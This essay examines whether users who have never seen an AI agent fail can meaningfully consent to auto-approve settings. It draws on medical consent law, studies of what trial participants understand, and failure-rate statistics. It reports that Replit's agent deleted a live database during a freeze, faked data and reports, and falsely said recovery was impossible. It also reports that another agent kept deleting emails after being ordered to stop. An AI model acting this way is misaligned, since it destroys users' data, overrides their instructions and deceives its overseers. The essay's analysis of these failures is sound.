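# Informed consent to AI risk by users who have never seen failures

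## What users agree to when they let an AI act without asking

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, and sending messages. Most of them let the user choose which actions need permission first, and many people make that choice before they have seen the agent make a serious mistake. Informed consent to AI risk concerns whether a person who has never seen a failure can accept the risk of one, and how much weight the company that makes the agent, an employer, or the same person a month later should give that acceptance.

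### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, began building an application on Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts. On 12 July he was delighted to have built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan and wrote that he was not even mad about it. The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with made-up data and reports. Tom's Hardware described him as still positive, on balance, at the end of day eight. On day nine he discovered that the agent had deleted his company's live database.

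Lemkin had authorised the agent to build an application. He had also declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr's own account counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the database throughout. When some queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that removed 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Its replies to Lemkin afterwards were that the data could not be recovered, which was false: he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. (Accounts differ on a further detail, some 4,000 records of fictional people. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, treats them as a cover for the deletion, while The Register lists them as a separate error.)

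Lemkin took a larger risk than he realized because two of his assumptions were wrong. He thought the copy of the application he was experimenting on had a separate database, but it shared one with the live version. He also thought that a freeze, once declared, would hold. He concluded that nothing in the product could enforce one, and reported that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted that complaint.

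Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with hindsight, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's report about the lost data instead of believing it. SaaStr also drew a broader lesson, that agents should start with few permissions and be given more as they prove reliable. That advice seems sensible, but much depends on what counts as proof. Someone who had applied it to Replit in the first week, when Lemkin was delighted, might well have given the agent more access.

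### How a product asks for permission

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with other software so that it can call and run external tools. Permission matters because an agent using these tools may delete a file by mistake before the user notices, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer is only text that the user can ignore.

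Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, combines *approval prompts* with *risk settings*. An approval prompt is a request, made while the agent works, for the user to allow or refuse one action. A risk setting is a standing choice about what the agent may do without asking first. Claude Code's main risk setting is what Anthropic calls a permission mode, and four of these modes are relevant here.

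| Mode | What goes ahead without an approval prompt | Who or what checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands | The user, before most edits, commands and network access |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | The user |
| auto | Most actions | A second AI model, the classifier, which blocks actions it judges dangerous or outside the request |
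| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | Almost nothing, apart from a few safeguards such as a prompt before deleting the home folder |

*Auto-approve* is the general name for any risk setting that lets actions run without approval prompts. The last two modes both fit this description, though their risks are very different. acceptEdits fits it for only one class of action. Having fewer prompts does not necessarily mean having less protection. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than people did when they clicked through prompts, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

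That advice appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced a change that complicates consent. New sessions on most plans now start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. The software shows a notice the first time. A user who ignores it is in auto mode without having chosen it, so we can say only that the user did not object.

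Lemkin's capital letters were instructions to the model, not a risk setting, and a model can fail to follow instructions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that in Claude Code the surrounding software enforces permission rules, while instructions typed into the conversation only shape what the model attempts. Auto mode makes typed instructions more reliable, because its classifier treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action. But the instruction can still be lost when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it, and Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a permission rule. Huang describes a similar loss in another product, OpenClaw. A researcher at Meta had told the agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait. Its memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in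 bulk and continued despite her repeated orders to stop.

### One action, a standing setting, and the terms of service

Answering an approval prompt is the simplest kind of consent. The user allows a proposed action, and the permission covers only that action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the usual model of consent and argues that it suits agents badly because they work over many steps and pass information along. The user may also be unable to tell from the prompt what is at stake, since the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A command to clear a table looks the same whether the table holds test data or customer records, and Lemkin, who believed his test data was stored elsewhere, could easily have approved it.

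In Huang's account, a user authorises a task, such as building a database application, and the product grants permission for operations, such as running a given command, but no one authorises the harm that results. A log could list 47 approvals without showing what outcome they would produce together. This explains well how a long series of reasonable steps goes wrong. It fits the Replit case less well than Huang suggests, because the agent deleted live data during a declared freeze, and an enforced check on that single command would at least have given Lemkin the chance to refuse.

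A standing setting covers actions the agent has not yet proposed, on tasks the user may not yet have thought of. A user can go from approving a single action to approving a standing setting by choosing one option in a prompt. Claude Code's approval prompts often include the option "Yes, don't ask again". For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), that answer applies permanently within the project, while for file edits it lasts until the session ends. Anthropic offers the option only when the prompt can display everything it would allow, so the user can at least read what the new rule covers. Some prompts also offer to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode, and no prompt could list everything auto mode would allow.

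A permission setting does not always do what its label suggests. Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three choices for each tool: always allow, needs approval, and blocked. The chatbot created an email draft without asking even though "needs approval" was selected. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the same company, they found no way within the application to withdraw access to a folder from an old session. They also criticise research prototypes that learn a rule from one decision and then apply it in all later circumstances. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) adds that an interface should make clear what a rule settles in advance and what it leaves for later, a requirement few products meet.

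Most people accept the terms of service before the agent has done anything. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the user responsible for all actions the service takes on the user's behalf, and has the user acknowledge that these may not be "error free or operate as you intended". The company limits its total liability, as far as the law permits, to $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater. Continued use after a change in the terms counts as agreement to the change. Replit likewise makes the user responsible for approving sensitive actions and asks for "a real review, not a click-through". These documents establish who bears a loss, but users can't learn from them how often losses happen or which future actions might cause one.

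The first time a user starts Claude Code's bypass mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The request resembles a clause in the terms of service, but accepting it works as a standing setting, because the software records the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. The user may have agreed to it on their first day of use.

These agreements may or may not amount to *informed consent*, which normally means voluntary permission from a competent person who has been told of the relevant risks and, on most accounts, understands them. Even well-informed users can consent only for themselves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent governs effects on people who never dealt with the agent. The executives in Lemkin's database were such people, and he could not have consented for them through any setting.

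### Three conditions that pass for inexperience

A *failure* is an action or output that harms the user's interests or departs from what the user wanted, whether or not the user notices. An "inexperienced" user may therefore have had no failures, or may have had some without noticing them.

Some users have little or no experience with the system. These *newcomers* may still know a great deal about it from documentation, news reports or a colleague's bad experience. Lemkin was a newcomer at the start of July 2025. If he had read Replit's guide closely, he would have known about rollback but still had no sense of how the agent behaved on his own project.

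Other people have used the system and noticed no failure. They have a *failure-free record*, which describes only what they saw. The agent may have made no mistakes, or it may have made some that nobody caught. By Lemkin's description, invented reports had hidden some of Replit's bugs until he found them. These users have more experience of the system than newcomers do, but they don't know what it is like when it goes wrong.

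The remaining group of users have noticed a failure, but Lemkin's case shows how specific their knowledge can be. He had already accused the agent of fabricating reports when it deleted the database, so the deletion was only the first failure of that severity he had seen. Although he had caught the agent making false statements, he still believed what it told him about recovery.

A noticed failure doesn't always make people more cautious in the long run, either. In a late 2025 post about 125 days of building with Replit, SaaStr (2025) reported more than ten live applications and called the agent part of the team. Replit had responded to the incident by separating test data from live data and improving its restore function, so Lemkin was now trusting a different product, and he knew much more about where the old one had failed. Simple forgetfulness therefore seems an unlikely explanation for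 his renewed trust.

### Ana's request

The middle condition, use without a noticed failure, is the hardest to judge. Ana, an invented user, is an example. She looks after the accounts and website of a small furniture shop. For two months she has used an agent that edits spreadsheets, updates web pages and sends routine emails to suppliers, asking before each action. She has allowed 200 actions and noticed nothing wrong, though she has checked only some of the results. She read the product's warnings when she signed up. Nobody is pressing her to switch on auto-approve, but she wants to because the prompts interrupt her work.

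The company that makes the agent could respect her choice by switching the setting on and treating the consequences as a risk she has accepted, just as it would for a user who had seen the agent fail. It could give her choice less weight because she has never seen a failure, for instance by still asking her before actions she could not undo. Or it could accept her choice for now and ask her again after a set period, a change in the product, or the first failure she notices.

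## What informed consent requires in medicine, and how often patients meet it

Ana wants to accept the risk of something she has never seen happen. Patients do this all the time. Most people who agree to an operation have never had it before, and hardly any have experienced its worst complications, so doctors, judges and philosophers have had to work out when such consent is valid.

### The elements of consent

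Writers on medical ethics usually break informed consent into five elements. The patient is *competent* to decide, the doctor *discloses* the relevant facts, the patient *understands* them, she acts *voluntarily*, and she *authorises* the treatment. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) discusses this list and a longer one from Beauchamp's textbook with James Childress. The longer list adds the doctor's recommendation of a plan and separates deciding in favour of the plan from authorising someone to carry it out.

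A patient who merely goes along with her doctor's proposal, or says nothing after hearing it, has not authorised the treatment in Beauchamp and Faden's sense. But when pollsters asked American physicians in 1982 what informed consent meant, only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. Most seemed to think it meant the doctor's explanation.

Beauchamp and Faden argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. A person gives informed consent in the first sense if she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her decision. She gives it in the second sense if her approval satisfies an institution's rules, whatever those rules are. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may meet only the first standard, because she is under age, while an adult who signs a form without reading it meets only the institution's. If Ana switches on auto-approve,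 the company will have her consent in the institutional sense as soon as she clicks, but it is much less clear whether she will have authorised the risk in the first sense.

Neither list of elements includes experience of the treatment. It could hardly do so, because then nobody could consent to a first operation. If inexperience spoils a person's consent, it must do so by spoiling one of the other elements, and understanding is the obvious candidate. (Voluntariness can fail too. An employee who must switch on auto-approve or lose her job is in a different position from Ana, whom nobody is pressing.)

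### What a doctor has to disclose

In February 1959 a surgeon named William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI typist who had severe pain between his shoulder blades. Spence later testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. Canterbury said Spence had not warned him of this danger, and when Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

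Spence thought the risk very slight and feared that mentioning it would put patients off surgery they needed. At the time, most American courts would have compared his conduct with what other doctors customarily disclosed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected that standard because the decision belongs to the patient, and relying on custom would let the medical profession control what patients know. Under the court's test, a doctor must disclose a risk if it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead.

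The severity of the harm counts as well as its probability, so even a very small chance of death may be material. But the court thought it unrealistic to expect doctors to discuss every remote risk, and it saw no duty to mention dangers that the patient has already discovered or that ordinary people know about, such as infection.

Courts have not set a numerical threshold for this test. *Hondroulis v. Schuhmacher*, a Louisiana case, lists some of the rulings. Judges required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss but excused silence about a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. They held another doctor liable for not mentioning that one to three women in a thousand become pregnant after a particular sterilisation procedure.

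The leading British case is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire in 1999, and complications left her son with serious disabilities. Diabetic women have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia during vaginal delivery, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck. Montgomery's obstetrician had not mentioned this risk, believing that most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if they knew of it and that this would be against their interests.

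The Scottish courts had focused on the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was small, at about 1 in 500 for nerve damage in the arm and much less for anything worse. The UK Supreme Court looked instead at the chance of the emergency itself, which is frightening and dangerous for the mother even when the baby is unharmed. The choice of event largely decided the case, and a company describing an AI agent has a similar choice. It could tell Ana how often the agent deletes the wrong file or how often a deleted file can't be recovered, and the second number would be far more reassuring.

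Montgomery won. The judges adopted a reasonable-person test much like the American one and added that a doctor must also disclose a risk if she knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to consider it significant. They took this second part from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced a small risk to the other. For a user of an AI agent, having no backups might be the equivalent of already being blind in one eye.

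In the same judgment, the court rejected an older British approach that gave more protection to patients who asked about risks, because the patients who know least are the least able to ask. Lemkin could hardly have asked Replit about the dangers of a shared database, because he did not know he had one. The court also held that doctors must have a conversation with patients that leaves them able to decide, and that bombarding them with technical detail and collecting a signature is not enough. Patients may decline to hear about the risks, but they have to make that clear.

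Both courts had to consider what the patient would have done with the missing information. The American judges distrusted hindsight and asked what a prudent person in Canterbury's position would have decided. The British judges asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done, and relied heavily on her doctor's evidence that she would have chosen a caesarean. The jury at Canterbury's second trial found against him. AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78* attributes the verdict partly to his having agreed to another operation after the first left him partly paralysed. That seems poor evidence that he would have accepted the first operation had he known the risk, because his options after the paralysis were different from those he had when he only had a sore back.

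### How much participants understand

Patients may not understand an explanation even when courts require doctors to give one. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers have repeatedly tested what participants knew about the trial they had joined. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 such studies, covering 135 groups of participants or their parents.

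| What the participant had to know | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| That this was research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| That taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
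| Alternative treatment after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the study compared treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| That benefit was uncertain | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

These are averages for separate items, so they do not measure how many people understood everything. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier review that put that figure at around half.

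The averages may overstate how well participants understood. Two thirds seemed to understand the risks, but only 55% could name one, and people did worse on several items when they answered in their own words than when they picked from a list. But some researchers waited months or years before testing anyone, and participants who answered late were less able to name a risk. Some of them had probably understood at the time and then forgotten. Forgetting matters less for an operation, which usually happens soon after the decision, than for a setting that stays in force after the user has forgotten what it covers.

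Nguyen and colleagues found no significant improvement on any item over thirty years, despite new guidelines and many attempts to write better forms. They suggest that understanding may already be as high as it can get, that trials have become harder to explain, or that nobody has tried hard enough. They also concede that their analysis may have been too weak to detect a gain.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and concluded that only a small minority of participants understand matters such as risks and side-effects. However, the results in their table vary widely. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% of participants understood the side-effects, while in a study in Botswana around 90% understood the risks. Because populations, questionnaires and explanations differ so much between studies, any single figure for what patients understand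 is rather doubtful. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* found that, among people who had taken part in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia, 47% understood the risks and only 26% realised that the survey was research.

In a study from Argentina included in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review, about 51% of participants rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when the researchers tested them. When a software user ticks a box labelled "I understand the risks", the company therefore learns very little about whether the user does understand them.

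### The therapeutic misconception

Someone can also know the individual facts and still misunderstand what kind of arrangement she has entered. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues named this problem the *therapeutic misconception* in a study that interviewed patients in trials that assigned treatments at random. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* reports that many of these patients believed they had received whichever medication was best for them personally. A participant with this misconception mistakes research, which aims at general knowledge, for ordinary care, which aims at her own good.

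Patients can make this mistake even when they repeat the explanation correctly. A cancer patient in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* accurately said that a computer would choose the treatment group at random, but then said that staff would enter details of the illness and the computer would determine which treatment was more appropriate. This patient might have passed a factual quiz on randomisation.

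Researchers disagree about how common the therapeutic misconception is. Nguyen and colleagues found it in about 38% of participants, but they defined it loosely, as not realising that success was uncertain. *Clinical features of Parkinson’s disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* notes that the field has had no agreed definition or measure of it, and that recent work challenges the view that most participants have it.

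*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes the misconception from *therapeutic misestimation*, in which a person knows what research is but gets the size of a risk or benefit wrong. How much a misestimate matters depends on the person. Underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips, for example, is a worse mistake for a professional violinist than for most people. Ana could make either kind of mistake. She might misestimate the risk, thinking that failures happen once in ten thousand actions when they happen once in a thousand. Or she might misunderstand the purpose of an automatic classifier, thinking that it is there to protect her shop when it only screens the agent's actions.

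People who misunderstand a study may be more willing to consent to it. In *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, 94% of people who got both questions about a study wrong were willing to enrol a relative in it, against 65% of those who got both right. Perhaps people who already want to take part read less carefully. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, a randomised experiment with 154 people and imaginary trials, explaining why research works as it does cut misconception scores from 30.9 to 24.9 but had little effect on willingness to join, which was 52% with the explanation and 56% without it. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it suggests that many people who consent under a misconception would have consented anyway.

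### What decision aids change

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or web pages that state the choice a patient faces, describe the benefits and harms of each option, and help her work out which matter most to her. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) combined 209 randomised trials of these aids, covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants, in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, a review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane.

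Compared with usual care, the aids raised scores on tests of knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. People who used one were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks and 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that was both informed and in line with their own values. This last result matters most for consent but has the weakest support, since it comes from only 21 of the trials and the reviewers call the evidence moderately certain. Consultations lasted only about a minute and a half longer when the clinician and patient used the aid together.

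Patients who used a decision aid made choices more in line with their values, but the difference in their later regret was small enough to be due to chance. Asking patients afterwards whether they regret a choice may therefore be a poor way to judge their consent.

A short decision aid for Ana could compare auto-approve with alternatives, such as approving edits in one folder only, and explain what she could lose under each and whether she could get it back. It would also include a question about how much the interruptions bother her. The medical trials suggest that this kind of content could help, but the people in them were facing cancer screening or joint replacement and had good reason to read carefully. Ana might read less carefully because she would be trying to get back to her spreadsheets.

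### Knowing the odds without knowing what it is like

A patient may know that an operation carries a 1% risk of paralysis and still have little idea what living with paralysis would be like. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings *affective forecasting*, and have found that people commonly overestimate how badly and for how long a misfortune will affect them. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked university teachers how happy they would be in the years after being denied tenure. They expected to be less happy than colleagues who had been denied tenure said they were.

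Studies of illness and disability show a similar gap. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume that such lives are miserable. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues repeatedly recorded the moods of dialysis patients and healthy people for *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but the healthy people predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy.

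One explanation is that healthy people fail to foresee how well they would adapt. Another is that patients come to judge their lives by a different standard, so "good" means something different to them than to an outsider. Even people with firsthand experience of a condition can disagree about how good life with it is. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found that people who used to have a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) rated life with one lower than people who still had one.

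The evidence from patients mostly suggests that inexperienced people take bad outcomes too seriously rather than too lightly, which weakens a simple argument for discounting Ana's choice. Ana also has more relevant experience than those patients did. She has probably lost a file or sent an embarrassing email before, so she knows roughly what many of an agent's failures would feel like. She is less likely to know what it is like when an agent gives a confident false account of what it has done, as Lemkin's did. She may adapt fairly quickly to losing her customer records, but the shop would still be without them.

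### Whether consent needs understanding at all

If a third of trial participants do not understand the risks, then either much research goes ahead without valid consent or valid consent requires less understanding than most writers suppose. Beauchamp and Faden hold the demanding view that a person who lacks substantial understanding has not authorised the intervention in the fuller sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes several less demanding views.

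Gopal Sreenivasan argues that researchers meet their obligation by giving people a real opportunity to understand. If a participant has a clear explanation and does not bother to follow it, she is responsible for not understanding, and her consent can still be valid. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver. A person sets aside a rule that would otherwise protect her, such as the rule against cutting her open, for a particular purpose. They hold that consent procedures exist mainly to prevent force, deceit and exploitation. People must therefore be able to get the relevant information if they suspect abuse, but nobody has to make sure that they absorb a full list of risks.

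Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich hold a position between these. They think that a researcher who has honestly explained the risks has avoided fraud, and that a participant's consent can be valid even if she fails to take in all of them. But in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* they insist that she must understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. On their view, Ana's consent would probably be valid if the company has been honest, because she knows that she is letting the agent act without asking. On Beauchamp and Faden's view, its validity would depend much more on what she thinks the agent might do.

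The main objection to the less demanding views is the case of a doctor who gives an excellent explanation and then notices that her patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. Almost everyone thinks she should explain again. She has deceived nobody, so preventing fraud cannot be the reason. The objection seems right, but it shows only that the doctor owes the patient another attempt. If that attempt also fails, the patient's consent might still be valid. A software company rarely sees an individual user misunderstand, but it may well learn from surveys or support requests that many users do. Leaving the explanation unchanged would then be hard to defend.

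The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a compromise from some recent writers that suits inexperienced people well. They hold that consent can be valid despite poor understanding if the person knows she understands poorly and prefers to go ahead. This would also cover transformative experiences, which may be impossible to grasp in advance. Ana could meet this condition without waiting for a failure, but it is harder than it sounds, because she would have to recognise that after 200 approvals without noticing a problem, she still hasn't learned what one looks like.

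Unlike consent, a refusal does not have to be informed to be binding. If a competent patient refuses surgery because of a simple factual mistake, the doctor may not operate, even if there is no time to correct the mistake. Likewise, software should let a user switch off auto-approve without requiring her to show that she understands it.

### From the clinic to the settings menu

The medical idea that transfers most easily is that consent should be more demanding when more is at stake. A patient can consent to a routine blood test by holding out her arm, without a long talk about the needle's remote risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of an intervention, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. On that basis, Ana could approve changes to the wording of a web page with little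 formality, but letting the agent pay suppliers unprompted would require much more robust consent. The company's interest in getting her to use the agent more heavily would be another reason for care.

Medicine's strictest rules also protect the patient's body, which software usually does not touch. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that a person can move out of a badly designed house but cannot move out of her body. Ana's spreadsheets are more like the house, because she can restore some from a backup and insure against other losses. Demanding surgical standards for every setting would therefore be excessive. That argument is weaker where the agent can reach confidential records or the money she lives on.

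In the software setting, no one fills the clinician's role. The conversation that the UK Supreme Court required depends on someone who knows the treatment, can find out what matters to the patient, and can tell when she doesn't understand. A company writes one warning for everyone and does not know which users have no backups. The agent might ask about backups, and it could tailor its explanation to the user's shop, which a leaflet cannot do. But the user would then be relying on the system that poses the risk to explain it, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data.

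Companies may also know less about their risks than doctors do. Montgomery's obstetrician could have told her the risk was 9–10%, but the developer of a new agent may have no reliable rate for serious failures on a particular user's tasks. Under medical ethics, patients can still give informed consent to early trials of a drug whose side effects are unknown, as long as they are told that nobody knows them yet. A company could likewise tell users that it does not know how often serious failures happen, though it may not want to say so on a settings page.

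Ana also makes more decisions than a patient, who may face one operation in a decade, while she answers several prompts on a typical working day. She cannot have a consultation about each one, so a standing setting is a reasonable response. But it comes close to what bioethicists call carte blanche consent, which lets a doctor do whatever she thinks appropriate. They usually discourage this and are more comfortable with narrower permissions and with waivers that the patient can take back. Since 2018, for example, American rules have let people who give blood in one study agree to its use in future research without approving each project. Ana can take her permission back too, but only for actions the agent has not yet taken.

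The product also changes after the user consents. Consent to surgery normally covers only the agreed procedure and ends when the operation is over, but auto-approve stays on through updates. The company may replace the underlying model, connect new tools or adjust what the classifier blocks without renaming the setting. Medical researchers who keep samples and records for years have a similar problem, and some use *dynamic consent*, which lets participants revise their choices as the research develops.

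## What a record without failures can tell a user

Ana's case for auto-approve rests on 200 actions in which she noticed nothing wrong. Even if every action carries the same risk, one failure does not make another more likely, and Ana would notice any failure, this record rules out less risk than it seems to.

### The rule of three

If each action independently has a probability p of failing, the chance that n actions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If Ana's agent fails on average once in 1,000 actions, she had an 82% chance of seeing no failure in her first 200 (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Over the next 2,000 actions, she would have an 86% chance of seeing at least one.

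The same formula gives an upper limit on p. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have left Ana with less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so the limit is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 200 clean actions the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%, so Ana's agent might almost never fail or might fail as often as once in every 67 actions.

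In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, which they took from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to surgeons. Some surgeons were then reporting keyhole operations without a single death. The researchers applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

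Ana's limit is looser still for any one kind of action. Suppose 100 of her 200 actions were spreadsheet edits, 60 were web page updates and 40 were emails. The limit for emails alone is 3/40, or 7.5%. But she should not combine the limits for each kind to get an overall limit. Their average, weighted by how often each kind occurs, is 4.5%, which is three times the limit for all 200 actions taken together. This is too pessimistic because all three worst cases are unlikely to be true at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about compounding pessimism in this way.

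### When auto-approve pays for itself

Whether 1.5% is low enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose auto-approve saves Ana one minute per action and a failure takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to fix. The setting saves time on average only if the agent fails less than once in 2,400 actions. If it fails once in 1,000, auto-approving 2,000 actions would save her about 33 hours, but she could expect to spend 80 hours fixing failures.

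She would need 7,200 actions without a failure for the rule of three to lower her limit to 1 in 2,400. She has been allowing about 100 a month, so that would take six years.

This calculation assumes that Ana would have stopped every failure if the agent had asked her first. If she would have caught only half, auto-approve adds half as many failures, and the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 1,200. The break-even rate also depends heavily on the type of action. If a badly worded web page takes five minutes to correct, the rate is 1 in 5, and about 15 updates without a failure are enough to support it. Ana's record may already justify auto-approve for changes she can easily undo, but it falls far short of justifying it for a command that could wipe out her customer list.

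### What other people's experience adds

The figure of 7,200 also requires Ana to be 95% sure that the failure rate is low enough. That is a sensible standard if one failure could close the shop. If she only wants to come out ahead on average, she should use the expected failure rate instead. To calculate it, she needs a prior, which is an estimate made before looking at her own record. A common prior treats earlier knowledge as if it were *a* failures in *m* actions. After *n* clean actions, the expected rate is then *a*/(*m* + *n*).

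Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters. In their example, 167 patients receive a new dye for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But doctors know that the old dye caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the limit falls to 0.11% with a prior built around that figure. The limit depends on how much weight the old dye's rate gets, but it stayed below 0.4% at every weight they tried.

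Using a prior meant to express ignorance does not avoid the problem, because there are several such priors and they give different results. One standard choice gives Ana an expected failure rate of 1 in 202, and another gives 1 in 402. To reach 1 in 2,400, she would need about 2,400 clean actions under the first and 1,200 under the second. Both are fewer than 7,200, but she is still far from either.

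Using the upper limit to be on the safe side can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The estimated chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% using the expected rate of false alarms, but 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit, because assuming more false alarms makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

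For Ana, the most useful prior would come from other users. Suppose the company reported one failure in 5,000 actions on work like hers, and she counted this as equivalent to watching those 5,000 actions herself. Her own record would then lower the estimate only from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5,200. A newcomer who had read the same report would be almost as well informed as Ana is after two months of use, and both could reasonably expect auto-approve to save them time. If the company had instead reported one failure in 1,000 actions, and Ana gave that report the weight of 1,000 actions, her estimate would be 1 in 1,200 and the setting would still not be worth using.

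Public data do not yet supply such a number. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gathers reports of 199 incidents involving AI agents. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Nobody knows how many actions went well over the same period, so these counts can't give a failure rate. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, does report a rate. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts, though most of those corrections presumably took minutes rather than days. A published failure rate would help Ana only if it separated small annoyances from serious losses.

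### Failures that come in runs

Engineers have long known that software failures tend to bunch together. An error can corrupt the program's internal state, or a difficult stretch of work can last for a while. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two parameters, p and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

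Suppose Ana's agent still fails once in 1,000 actions on average, but each failure has a 90% chance of making the next action fail too. Failures then come in runs of about ten, with long gaps in between. Her chance of seeing no failures in 200 actions rises from 82% to 98%, so a clean record is less informative. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to about 12.5%.

Salako and Zhao also found that a lengthening clean record can eventually *reduce* confidence in a system. At first, each success makes it more likely that the system is reliable. But an assessor who suspects that results are linked must also consider that the tests may be too easy or that failures are going undetected. After enough successes, the assessor starts to give these explanations more weight. A few isolated failures can therefore leave the assessor more confident than none at all, because they show that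 the tests can expose a failure and that the system recovers afterwards. These results describe the worst case, because Salako and Zhao calculate the least confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs could justify. Many people would reasonably be less suspicious. The decline also disappears for software simple enough to be entirely free of faults, such as some reactor safety systems, but nobody would put an AI agent in that class.

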